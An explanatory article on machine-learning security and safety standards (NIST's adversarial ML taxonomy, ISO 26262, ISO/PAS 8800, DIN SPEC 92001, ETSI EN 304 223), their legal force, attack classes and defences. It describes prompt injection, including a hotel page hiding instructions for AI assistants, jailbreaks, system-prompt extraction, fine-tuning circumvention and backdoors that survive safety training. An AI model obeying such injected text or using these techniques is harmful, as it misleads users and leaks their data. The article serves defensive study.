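# Security and safety standards for machine learning: NIST, ISO 26262, ETSI, ITU and DIN

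## What are these standards, and what force do they have?

Security and safety standards for machine learning are published documents that set out terms, requirements, test methods or working processes for systems with a learned component, a part whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data instead of programming directly. Several bodies publish them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), have national standards bodies as members. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) belongs to the United Nations. In Europe, the German institute DIN, the telecommunications body ETSI and the partner organisations CEN and CENELEC do much of the work.

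Almost none of these documents are law. ETSI's *Understanding standards* includes the World Trade Organization's definition of a standard, which ends "with which compliance is not mandatory". A document can still constrain people when legislators, customers and judges use it, and how far they can rely on it depends partly on who agreed to it.

The starting point is a group of documents from 2018 to 2020. ISO issued the second edition of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, in 2018. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), which NIST circulated as draft report IR 8269, proposed a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. Meanwhile, temporary German consortia were writing the first two parts of DIN SPEC 92001, a series of specifications for the quality of AI modules. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions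 and the NIST draft with attacks, but the systems they cover can both include machine learning components.

### How a learned component differs from written code

A camera system that brakes for pedestrians has to find them in the picture and decide when to brake. The braking decision can be ordinary code that brakes if an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance, and a reviewer can check that line against the requirement. The part that finds pedestrians is a trained model. Engineers collect a large set of images, people mark the pedestrians in them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its output agrees with the marks as often as possible, which produces a file with no line that describes a pedestrian.

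*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) reduces the difficulty to the question of how to specify pedestrian recognition. The car standard's development process assumes that engineers specify a component's behaviour completely and then verify each refinement against that specification. Written rules can define only part of a category like "pedestrian", and examples have to supply the rest. Some rules still help. Pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, so a filter can reject taller detections, but this removes only a few false alarms and doesn't help find pedestrians the model missed. Engineers can also specify the training data in detail and verify the data against that specification, though this checks the detector only indirectly. The remaining suggestions work around the learned component by running several recognisers trained on different data and treating disagreement as a warning, or by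 letting the model choose only among behaviours that engineers already know to be safe.

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, that established analytical methods need an explicit model of the system and so do not carry over directly to machine learning. Maintenance adds to the difficulty, because fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular task) changes the model's weights and makes earlier proofs and validation obsolete. A supplier who retrains a pedestrian detector on snow scenes can therefore no longer rely on the evidence gathered for the earlier version.

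Dependence on data also exposes machine learning to attacks that traditional software does not face. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, gives the example of stop signs that models misread as speed-limit signs. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, for instance by adding street scenes in which pedestrians are labelled "background", and the model learns the error.

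### Security, functional safety and robustness

Standards writers pursue three aims that are easy to confuse. One is security, which means protecting the camera system against people who want it to fail. Vassilev and colleagues cover only security, and leave out design flaws that make a system inaccurate without an attacker.

Functional safety concerns malfunctions, such as a broken sensor, a short circuit or a bug. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) summarises ISO 26262 as defining safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic components. Under this definition, a learned detector that overlooks a pedestrian at dusk has not malfunctioned if every chip and every line of code does what its designers intended. The paper counts such failures to comprehend the surroundings among the standard's limitations.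 ISO covers them in a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). According to Simkin's *AI and Functional Safety* (2023), its scope includes both inadequate specifications and inadequate performance.

Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when something disturbs its inputs. The word tells a buyer very little unless the disturbance is specified. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) frames this as "Robustness to what?", with possible answers from the quality standard ISO/IEC 25059 that range from unseen data and environmental conditions to adversarial data. Fog and an attacker both disturb a camera's picture, but only the attacker looks for the model's weak spots, so a good score on foggy images is poor evidence about attacks.

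Texts define robustness differently. Vassilev and colleagues define it as the ability to withstand security and privacy attacks. According to *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024), the EU's AI Act splits the subject between Article 15(4), which calls for resilience against errors, faults and inconsistencies, and Article 15(5), which calls for cybersecurity measures against adversarial and poisoning attacks.

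*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) works through an assurance argument for a component that detects tracks. An assurance argument is a structured claim, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. This one divides "lack of robustness" into malicious attack and natural variation such as sensor noise. For attacks, the developers may argue that adversarial robustness is irrelevant to the use case, provided that a team with expertise in safety, AI and the application domain approves. The team is not required to have security expertise, which looks like a weakness because the judgement depends on how likely an attack is.

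### Kinds of document and how each is agreed

NIST invites comments on a draft report, and its own Editorial Review Board approves the final text without a vote of outside parties. NIST describes its Interagency or Internal Reports, the "IR" series, as covering interim and final results, and projects of "transitory or limited interest". IR 8269 stayed a draft. Comments closed in January 2020, and in March 2023 NIST replaced it with the draft of a new report, AI 100-2. That report became final in January 2024, and NIST published the next edition in March 2025. The 2025 edition carries a notice that it is voluntary and lacks the "force or effect of law".

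ISO and IEC decide by ballot among national bodies, and under the directives of ISO/IEC (2026) the approval threshold depends on the type of document. A full International Standard needs votes in favour from two-thirds of the participating members of a committee, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against. Abstentions do not count. If 24 participating members vote for or against and nobody else votes, a standard needs 18 votes in favour, because at most 6 can be against. With the same 24 voters, a technical specification (TS), meant for subjects still under development, needs 16. A publicly available specification (PAS), meant for urgent market needs, needs 13, as does a technical report (TR).

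A technical specification (TS) or publicly available specification (PAS) may contain requirements, but a technical report (TR) may contain neither requirements nor recommendations. ISO must convert a PAS into another kind of document or withdraw it within six years. ISO's help pages describe a PAS as representing broader consensus than a TS, but the ballot rules suggest the opposite.

The car industry's programme, as Simkin described it in March 2023, included all four kinds. ISO 21448 was already a standard, ISO/TS 5083 on automated driving was in draft, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety was nearly ready, and ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles was due within a year. The PAS did not appear until December 2024, so even the quick route can be delayed. The catalogue entry for the PAS, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), already marks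 it for revision.

A DIN SPEC requires much less agreement. Under DIN's (2024) procedure, anyone may propose one, and three organisations are enough to form the consortium that writes it. The members need not represent different interests. They share the costs and approve the text by simple majority, so two votes are enough in a consortium of three. Publishing a draft for comment is optional. DIN's *Today's idea. Tomorrow's standard* advertises "No obligation to reach a consensus" as an advantage, along with completion in a few months. KAN (2024), the German commission for occupational safety in standardisation, accepts that such speed can suit fast-moving fields like IT. It objects to DIN SPECs on workplace safety because the ordinary rules on committee membership, participation and approval do not fully apply to them. This objection would apply to a specification for the learned component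 of a driverless forklift.

An edition of a DIN SPEC may last at most six years. The first part of DIN SPEC 92001, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), reached that limit in April 2025, though DIN's catalogue still lists it as current. The second part, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), covers robustness and dates from December 2020.

ETSI also has a fast and a slow route to publication, and its AI security requirements have gone through both. The fast route produces a technical specification, which the committee that drafts it also approves. In April 2025 the committee on securing AI completed one, TS 104 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). To become a European Standard (EN), the text then had to pass a public enquiry and a vote of national standards organisations, which requires at least 71% of the weighted votes, according to ETSI's *Standards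 making process*. It passed and took effect as EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. That deadline binds the standards bodies, but developers remain free to ignore the text. ETSI's drafting rules forbid the word "must" and express requirements with "shall", which applies to those who choose to claim conformity.

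The ITU publishes Recommendations. Its members approve them, and they bind nobody until a national law or a contract takes them up.

A harmonised standard is a European Standard written at the request of the European Commission. According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), the request names the legal provisions that need support and sets target dates. A technical committee then drafts the text, the national bodies hold an enquiry and a formal vote, and the standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal. The request for the AI Act is M/613, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports more than 1,000 contributing experts. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the standards were still in development, past their 2025 target, and none had been cited in the Journal.

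The AI Standards Hub reports that EN 304 223, by contrast, went through the procedure ETSI uses to adopt its members' own proposals. ETSI uses a different procedure for Commission requests. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), accordingly lists "None" under directives or regulations. The label "European Standard" therefore does not by itself imply a link to European law.

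### How a voluntary text gains force

A standard gains force most directly through legislation, which can require its use outright. EU law more often relies on harmonised standards, which are optional, but following one gives a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. Many countries also require type approval for cars, meaning that an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. The manufacturer can submit work done to an ISO standard as evidence for approval, even if the regulation does not prescribe that standard.

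Contracts can make a standard binding even where no law requires it. DIN's *An introduction to standardization* gives the example of a customer's general purchase terms. If a carmaker includes ISO 26262 in such terms, every supplier that signs them must comply with it.

After a product causes damage, German courts use standards to judge whether it was defective and whether its maker took due care, according to DIN's *Standards and the law*. Compliance can count as prima facie evidence of due care, but it does not release the manufacturer from liability, and a manufacturer who ignored the standard may prove care in some other way. DIN has an interest in this account because it publishes the standards. The account is also about full DIN Standards, and a DIN SPEC approved by two companies would presumably carry less weight in court.

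According to KAN's *Judges consider standards and specifications to be highly "informative"*, courts treat every part of a standard as merely informative, including its requirements, because only the law binds them. Judges may therefore draw on explanatory passages as readily as on requirements. In a dispute over a contract that calls for a standard, however, probably only the requirements matter. On that view, a technical report could help show a court what the state of the art was, but be nearly useless as a contract term.

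The table lists the main documents by date. It includes ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard that ISO wrote with SAE International, an engineering society.

| Document | Body | Date | Kind | What could make it binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, functional safety of road vehicles | ISO | 2018 (second edition) | International Standard | A contract or a law that requires it; also serves as evidence in type approval and in court |
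| DIN SPEC 92001-1, AI quality model | DIN | April 2019 | DIN SPEC | A contract |
| Draft IR 8269, by Tabassi and colleagues | NIST | October 2019 | Draft report | Nothing; obsolete since March 2023 |
| DIN SPEC 92001-2, robustness | DIN | December 2020 | DIN SPEC | A contract |
| ISO/SAE 21434, vehicle cybersecurity | ISO and SAE | 2021 | International Standard | As for ISO 26262 |
| ISO 21448, safety of the intended functionality | ISO | 2022 | International Standard | As for ISO 26262 |
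| ISO/IEC TR 5469, functional safety and AI | ISO and IEC | 2024 | Technical report | Contains no requirements to enforce |
| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in road vehicles | ISO | December 2024 | Publicly available specification | A contract; six-year limit falls in 2030 |
| AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues | NIST | March 2025 | Report | Nothing in itself |
| TS 104 223, baseline AI security | ETSI | April 2025 | Technical specification | A contract |
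| ISO/TS 5083, automated driving | ISO | 2025 | Technical specification | A contract |
| EN 304 223, baseline AI security | ETSI | December 2025 | European Standard | A contract; no EU law listed in Estonia's catalogue |
| Standards for the AI Act | CEN and CENELEC | In development in January 2026 | Intended harmonised standards | Remain optional; presumption of conformity once cited |

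## What does NIST's taxonomy of attacks cover?

NIST's taxonomy is meant to give other standards, and the people who build and test AI systems, common names for attacks. It sets no requirements for products. The current edition sorts attacks along five axes and gives most of them a number.

### The 2019 draft and its critics

Tabassi and colleagues compiled their draft, IR 8269, from more than a dozen papers on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned components. They based their three main headings on risk assessment, with attacks corresponding to threats, defences (or the lack of them) to vulnerabilities, and consequences to harm.

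Earlier surveys treated consequences as part of the attack, under what the adversary intends. Tabassi and colleagues separated the two because the outcome also depends on the defences and may differ from what the attacker wanted. Suppose someone poisons a pedestrian detector's training data to make it overlook people in yellow coats, but the tampering ruins the detector's accuracy for everyone and the developers withdraw it. The attacker intended a few chosen errors, which the draft calls an "integrity violation", but the consequence was an unusable model, an "availability violation". The draft also has "confidentiality violations", in which an attacker learns something about the model or its data.

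Three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) objected in *Comments on NIST IR 8269* that a system can only be secure relative to a security policy, a statement of what needs protection. Their example is a camera model that counts people and can save a thumbnail picture of each one. At a door with a badge reader and a PIN pad, the thumbnails help with audits, and a person the model misses may be an intruder. In a pharmacy that counts its queue to plan staffing, a missed customer only makes the forecast a little worse, but the thumbnails violate a policy that protects customers' identities. SEI wanted NIST to add "security policy" to the draft's vocabulary, but the 2025 glossary still has no entry for it.

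SEI also thought the draft followed the academic literature too closely. Most of that literature is about classifiers, so the draft defined poisoning as an attempt to increase the number of misclassified samples. This definition leaves out systems that group data without labels. Little of the literature covers how organisations run a model after release. Operators often keep benchmark data to check that the model still works, and an attacker who tampers with that data could hide a decline in performance. Neither the draft nor the 2025 index has a name for this attack.

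NIST corrected its definition of poisoning, which in the current edition means any interference with a model during training, whatever kind of error results. SEI had asked NIST to make its vocabulary consistent with its own cybersecurity terms, but NIST moved further from them. Tabassi and colleagues had used "confidentiality" as the general term and "privacy" for personal data. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" for both, so stealing a model's weights counts as a privacy compromise, although they acknowledge that "confidentiality" is the more common word in cybersecurity.

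### The editions of AI 100-2

NIST took more than three years to replace the draft. In December 2020, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Artificial Intelligence Adversarial Machine Learning*, still listed the comments as under review. Alina Oprea of Northeastern University and Apostol Vassilev of NIST then wrote the March 2023 draft of AI 100-2, which stayed open for comment until the end of September. The first final edition had four authors, and the 2025 edition had six, including one from the US AI Safety Institute and one from the UK AI Security Institute.

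The 2025 edition drops the three headings of 2019. It classifies only attacks, describes mitigations under each class, and records the attacker's goal instead of the actual consequence. It would therefore classify the yellow-coat poisoning as an attempted integrity violation, and none of its axes would record that the model became unusable.

NIST (2025) announced that it would update the report every year. The slide presentation *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025) lists the next edition with the placeholder "e202X". No 2026 edition seems to have appeared. The OECD's catalogue of AI policies, last updated in May 2026, still lists the March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on adversarial machine learning threats* also ends with that edition. The delay matters most for the pages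 on AI agents, where knowledge has changed fastest.

### The five axes

NIST first classifies attacks by the type of system they target. Predictive AI outputs a label or a number, as a pedestrian detector does, while generative AI produces text, images or other content. The 2025 edition has a separate taxonomy for each, though the two overlap a good deal.

The taxonomy also classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life cycle. During training, an attacker can influence what the model learns. After deployment the model is usually fixed, so the attacker has to use its inputs or the material it processes. An attack at an early stage can affect many later products, because generative models often go through several organisations before they reach a user. One company trains a general model on data from the internet, another adapts it to a task, and a third builds an application around it.

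The attacker's goal is defined by the property that the attack violates:

- *Availability*: other people can't get timely and reliable use of the system.
- *Integrity*: the system performs wrongly, in a way that suits the attacker.
- *Privacy*: restricted information leaks, whether about people, the training data or the model.
- *Misuse*: a user gets around restrictions that the owner has placed on a generative model, for instance on dangerous advice.

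Capability means what the attacker can control. For predictive AI, the attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs after deployment, or may only be able to send queries and see the answers. The taxonomy also includes "label limit", which means the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. For generative AI, it adds "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that a model will later process.

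The taxonomy treats an attacker's knowledge as a separate category because an attacker may know a great deal about a system without being able to change it. For example, anyone can study a model whose weights are public, but that gives them no control over the copy on a bank's server. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may still be able to query it. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical. White-box attacks rest on strong assumptions, but testers use them to test how well a system would withstand the worst possible adversary.

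### Attacks on predictive AI

Evasion happens after deployment and leaves the model untouched. The attacker starts from an input x that the model f classifies correctly, picks a wrong answer t, and looks for the smallest change δ for which

f(x + δ) = t.

An attacker with white-box knowledge can calculate how the model's output responds to each part of the input and change the input in the most damaging direction. An attacker with only query access can estimate that direction from the model's answers, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also train a substitute model, find an adversarial example for it and try that example on the real target. This often works because different models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

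Attackers outside the laboratory seem to use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which passes doubtful cases to human analysts. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such cases. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the optimisation common in the academic literature. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool its verification with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. A defence that stops only tiny calculated changes might do little against either group.

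Poisoning happens during training. The simplest form degrades the whole model. Researchers did this to a spam filter by adding "spam" messages full of words from legitimate mail, so that the filter began to block legitimate mail too. Developers can usually notice damage on this scale because the model's overall accuracy drops.

Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because it changes the model's answer only for a few chosen inputs. An attacker who controls the labels can do this by inserting several mislabelled examples. Often, though, someone else does the labelling. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-sharing service, but antivirus tools decide whether it is labelled malicious. An attacker who can't change the labels can use a clean-label attack, which alters the content of correctly labelled examples so that the model still learns to give the wrong answer.

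A backdoor is a hidden rule that the attacker can switch on later. The attacker adds a small pattern, such as a white square, to some training images and labels them all as one class. The model learns to associate the square with that class, so it behaves normally on ordinary images but assigns any image with the square to the attacker's chosen class. A backdoor normally requires the attacker to control both some of the training data and the later input that carries the pattern. No other type of attack in the literature combines these two capabilities. Backdoors also have a clean-label version, which usually takes more poisoned examples.

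Model poisoning changes the model directly. Most research on it concerns federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server. A malicious participant can send an update that lowers the shared model's accuracy or plants a backdoor. Many of these backdoors fade if the attacker stops taking part.

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning is difficult in practice because it requires some control over training. The cases they document are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within 24 hours of its release in 2016, mass mailings meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter, and manipulated ransomware samples on the service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from new data after release, so outsiders could influence their training. These cases are weaker evidence about a pedestrian detector that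 a carmaker trains once on its own recordings.

Energy-latency attacks need only query access. The attacker sends inputs that require unusually heavy computation, which slows the model, heats the hardware and uses up energy. Vassilev and colleagues class this as an attack on availability, but in a braking system a late but correct answer could be as dangerous as a wrong one.

The privacy attacks also mostly work through queries. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. That fact can be sensitive, for instance if the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they were trained on, so the simplest attack measures the model's error on the record and guesses that it was in the training data if the error is below a threshold, such as the average error on training examples.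 More elaborate versions train many imitation models, with and without given records, to learn how the two kinds differ. Related attacks reconstruct training data or infer an overall property of it, such as the share of records from a certain demographic group.

In model extraction, an attacker infers a model's architecture or parameters from its answers to many queries. The target may be a model that a company sells access to while keeping its design secret. According to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, recovering an exact copy is impossible, and attackers can realistically aim only for a different model that performs about as well. Extraction is often preparation for another attack, because knowing more about the model lets an attacker mount stronger white-box attacks on it.

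### Attacks on generative AI

Generative models are open to many of the same attacks, and poisoning is in some ways easier. Their developers collect text and images from across the internet, and publishers often distribute large datasets as lists of web addresses. Someone who buys one of the listed domains can change what developers download from it. Vassilev estimates that poisoning about 0.001% of the data can cause failures.

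Supply-chain attacks work because few organisations train large models themselves. An attacker can publish a useful pre-trained model with a backdoor and wait for others to build on it. Researchers have found that such backdoors can survive fine-tuning and additional safety training. They are also harder to spot than backdoors in open-source software, because nobody can audit a model's weights line by line.

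Prompt injection has no close counterpart in predictive AI. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any material it should work on, such as a web page, as one stream of text, so text that should only be data can act as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a web form passes commands to a database.

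In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's user. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that gets a model to produce output its developers have tried to block. Some jailbreaks exploit conflicts between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others put a request in a form that the model can process but its safety training did not cover, such as an uncommon language. Users can also try to extract the developer's hidden instructions. Researchers recovered more than 60% of these instructions for some combinations of model and dataset, using a small, fixed set of questions.

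In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content the model will process later, such as an email, a document or a web page. The attacker never has to use the system, and the victim is often its user. Researchers have shown that injected text can make a model give false summaries, disable its search function or leak a user's data. An injected email could also instruct an email assistant to send copies of the email to everyone in the user's address book, spreading like a computer worm.

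Injection attacks can do more harm when they target AI agents. An agent is software that repeatedly prompts a model, uses the output to choose and operate tools, and puts the results into the next prompt. Each result from an outside source is another opportunity for injection, and a successful attack can cause actions such as running the attacker's code or sending files out of the system. The section on agents in the 2025 edition has only two paragraphs, which describe security research on agents as at an early stage and add no new class of attack.

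Misuse became a separate goal because jailbreaks did not fit the other three. A jailbroken system may be available, leak nothing and do exactly what its user asks, but still violate its owner's restrictions. Attackers who can fine-tune a model can also bypass these restrictions, since further training can remove its tendency to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues call this "fine-tuning circumvention".

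### The NISTAML identifiers

The 2025 edition introduced an index that gives each class an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. The first two digits indicate the group (01 for availability, 02 for integrity, 03 for privacy, 04 for misuse and 05 for the supply chain), and the third indicates the class within that group. Vassilev's reasons for introducing the index included more precise references and support for products that check compliance.

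| Attack class | Identifier (NISTAML) | What the attacker typically controls | Where the index lists it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | .022, or .025 if black-box | Inputs after deployment, or queries | Integrity |
| Data poisoning | .013 | Training data | Availability; for generative AI also integrity |
| Clean-label poisoning | .012 | Training examples, but not their labels | Availability and integrity |
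| Targeted poisoning | .024 | Training data | Integrity |
| Backdoor poisoning | .023, or .021 if clean-label | Training data and later inputs | Integrity; for generative AI also privacy |
| Model poisoning | .011, .026 or .051 | The model | Availability, integrity or supply chain |
| Energy-latency attack | .014 | Queries | Availability |
| Model extraction | .031 | Queries | Privacy |
| Membership inference | .033 | Queries | Privacy |
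| Indirect prompt injection | .015 | Documents or web pages | Availability, integrity and privacy |
| Direct prompt injection | .018 | Queries | All four goals |

The numbering is not fully systematic. Indirect prompt injection has a number from the availability group, although the index also lists it under integrity and privacy. Model poisoning has three numbers. The supply-chain group describes a route of attack rather than a goal. The misuse group has no class numbers of its own and reuses .018 from another group. Fine-tuning circumvention has no number. Two numbers, .016 for availability attacks by indirect injection and .017 for time-consuming background tasks, appear in the text but not in the index.

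This could be a problem for the compliance products that Vassilev has in mind. A supplier might test only whether injected text can falsify a summary, not whether it can steal the user's emails, and still report that it has covered NISTAML.015. To prevent this, a contract or test report would have to name the attacker's goal as well as the number.

### A stop sign and a web page

Suppose someone puts black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a car's camera system classifies it as a speed-limit sign. NIST's taxonomy classifies this attack as evasion (NISTAML.022). The system is predictive, because it assigns the sign to one of a fixed set of classes. The attack takes place after deployment and doesn't alter the model. Its goal is an integrity violation, since the system gives a wrong answer that suits the attacker. The attacker needs control over the input, which Vassilev and colleagues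 call "testing data control" even when the attacker changes a real object rather than the digital image. They discuss the sticker attack among white-box attacks, in which the attacker uses full knowledge of the model to choose the pattern.

If the attacker knew nothing about the model's design and found the pattern by sending it queries, the identifier would instead be .025, black-box evasion. If the attacker had earlier slipped pictures of stop signs with the same stickers, labelled as speed limits, into the training data, the stickers would be the trigger for a backdoor, .023. An engineer looking at the sign could not tell these cases apart, but the remedies differ. With a backdoor, the maker would have to examine the training data and probably the model's suppliers.

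The 2019 draft would have listed the "physical domain" as the target and "source-target misclassification" as the consequence, because the model classifies one particular kind of sign as another. It also had a category for stickers that only make the model less confident in the right answer. The 2025 definition of evasion requires the classification to change, so it does not obviously cover that milder result, even though a car might brake later because of it.

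Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to compare hotels. One hotel's web page contains instructions, invisible to human visitors, for any AI system to recommend this hotel and leave out bad reviews. The assistant reads the page and follows the instructions. The system is generative and the attack comes after deployment. The attacker's capability is resource control, because the attacker controls a page that the assistant retrieves. The attacker can have minimal knowledge and doesn't need to know which model the assistant uses. The goal is an integrity violation, because the user gets advice that serves the hotel. This attack is indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), and the index also has an entry for the result, "misaligned outputs" (NISTAML.027).

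Different hidden text would change the attacker's goal but not the attack's number. An instruction to send the user's private messages to an outside address would be a privacy compromise, with .039 ("compromising connected resources") as the more specific entry. An instruction not to use the search function would be an attack on availability. If the user typed the text into the assistant, it would count as direct prompt injection, .018. If the hotel published the same text hoping a developer would collect it as training data, the attack would be data poisoning, .013, because the model would process the text during training rather than while answering a user.

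### What the taxonomy leaves out

The taxonomy covers only attacks, so its five axes don't include snow on a stop sign, though snow can cause the same misreading as stickers. Vassilev calls errors, hallucinations and implementation flaws "inherent" risks and leaves them to other standards. He also leaves out ordinary cybersecurity flaws in the platform a model runs on, so a stolen password that gives access to the weights is a matter for traditional security. An agent that breaks its owner's rules without outside interference would also fall outside the taxonomy, although some of the damage could look the same as after an injection.

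SEI's comments show why it is awkward to draw the line at intention. Suppose the people counter overlooks people in winter hats. At the secured door, this is a security risk even if the hat is ordinary, because an intruder wearing one could slip in behind an employee. In the pharmacy, it would be only a robustness issue, even if someone had designed the hat to fool the model. By SEI's reasoning, the door's owner needs to know about the problem whether or not anyone has exploited it yet, but someone who looks only for the attacks in NIST's index might miss it.

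The taxonomy also gives no likelihoods for attacks. Tabassi and colleagues wrote that they did not try to quantify them, and expected risk to depend heavily on the application. The 2025 edition describes real incidents but does not estimate how often any class of attack occurs. The space given to a class is a poor guide to how likely it is, because it reflects how much researchers have published. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024, and do not claim to cover them all.

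NIST also does not set an acceptable level of risk, which Vassilev and colleagues consider too dependent on context for a general recommendation. They deliberately leave aside how organisations should decide whether to use a system given the attacks on it. A carmaker can use the index to check that its engineers have considered stickers on road signs, backdoors and poisoned data, but not to decide how many misread signs are too many.

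## Which defences does NIST describe, and what limits does it admit?

Vassilev and colleagues pair each class of attack with mitigations, which reduce a risk but may not remove it. The evidence for most of these mitigations comes from experiments. Nobody has proved that widely used machine learning algorithms are secure in the way cryptographers can prove some methods secure under stated conditions, so a new attack can defeat a defence that has worked so far.

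### Adversarial training against evasion

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to make its average loss L, a measure of error, as low as possible. In adversarial training, the developers also attack the model while they train it. For each image x with the correct label y, an algorithm looks for the small change δ that raises the loss most. The model then learns from the altered image, still with its correct label. Training therefore looks for the θ that minimises the average over all examples of

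max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), where the size of δ is at most r.

The developers choose the limit r. During training, a road-sign classifier would see many stop signs with misleading patterns, all labelled "stop". Stronger attacks in training make the model more resilient, but it may still fail against changes outside the limit. A sticker alters a few pixels a great deal, so training against faint changes across the whole image might not help much against it.

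Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. If the search for δ takes ten steps, each image needs about ten extra passes through the model. The training also usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary images. Vassilev and colleagues warn that the computation may become prohibitive for models that combine several kinds of data, such as images and text, as the number of combinations grows.

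NIST names only two other approaches as having held up against evasion. Randomised smoothing adds noise to the input and takes the most likely answer, while formal verification proves that small changes to the input cannot alter the answer.

A model can also lose robustness after training. To run it on a phone or other small device, developers often store its parameters with fewer digits, which is called quantisation. The rounding errors can make the model easier to attack. Researchers have built language models that seem harmless at full precision but become harmful when quantised, so testing only the original model is not enough.

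### Cleaning and tracing data against poisoning

Data sanitisation means removing poisoned examples before training. An early method for spam filters tested each example by training with and without it, and dropped the example if it made the filter less accurate. Later methods need less computation and look for examples that differ from the rest.

These methods work best against large-scale poisoning. In the yellow-coat attack on a pedestrian detector, a few mislabelled pictures might hardly change overall accuracy, so an accuracy test could miss them. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against", and cite a proof that some attacks on a whole subgroup of the data are impossible to prevent.

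Defenders can also examine the finished model for backdoors. One method searches for a small pattern that reliably makes the model assign any image to the same class. Such a pattern is probably the attacker's trigger, and defenders can then retrain the model or remove parts of it. The search generally assumes a fixed pattern, but newer triggers change position or depend on the image. Another method trains a separate classifier to recognise models with backdoors, but the developers first have to train thousands of example models for it to learn from.

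Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. For example, developers can divide the training data into 100 separate parts, train a model on each, and use the most common prediction. Each poisoned image can then affect only one model. If 70 models predict "pedestrian" and 30 predict "background", an attacker needs at least 20 poisoned images to produce even a tie. However, each model learns from only a hundredth of the data, which probably makes it less accurate.

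Provenance checks detect tampering with a dataset between publication and download. The publisher lists a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, for each file. The developer recalculates the hashes after downloading and discards any file that doesn't match. This would detect pictures replaced by someone who bought an expired web domain, but not poison that was already in the data when the publisher calculated the hashes.

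Vassilev recommends scanning downloaded models before use, but also calls model weights "meaningless to scan". Scanning is still useful because common file formats can run hidden code when someone loads the model, and a scanner may find that code, though it won't find a backdoor encoded in the weights. Some researchers have designed backdoors that are provably undetectable, but Vassilev and colleagues leave open whether these are practical.

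### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from the result of a computation. Suppose developers can train on a dataset D or on D′, which is identical except that it lacks one patient's record. Training involves chance, so either dataset can produce many different models. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

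P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε is the "privacy budget", and δ (unrelated to the change to an image above) allows for a small probability of accidental leakage. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely with the patient's record as without it. An attacker who starts with even odds on whether the record was in the data can then be right at most 73% of the time.

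The most widely used training algorithm of this kind, DP-SGD, limits how far any one example can move the model's parameters and adds random noise to each update. More noise lowers ε but usually makes the model less accurate, so developers often accept a high ε. The 2020 US census release used an ε of 19.61, which guarantees almost nothing, since it allows a result to be more than 300 million times as likely with a record as without it.

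The actual protection may be much better, because the mathematics assumes the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring it through privacy auditing. Auditors insert easily recognised artificial records, called "canaries", into the training data and check how well an attack can detect them. An audit shows only the minimum amount of information that leaks, because a better attack might reveal more.

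Differential privacy protects individual records. It offers no guarantee against model extraction, and several studies found that it failed to stop attackers from inferring properties of groups in the data. A company can make extraction harder by limiting queries and looking for suspicious ones, though well-resourced attackers can get around both measures.

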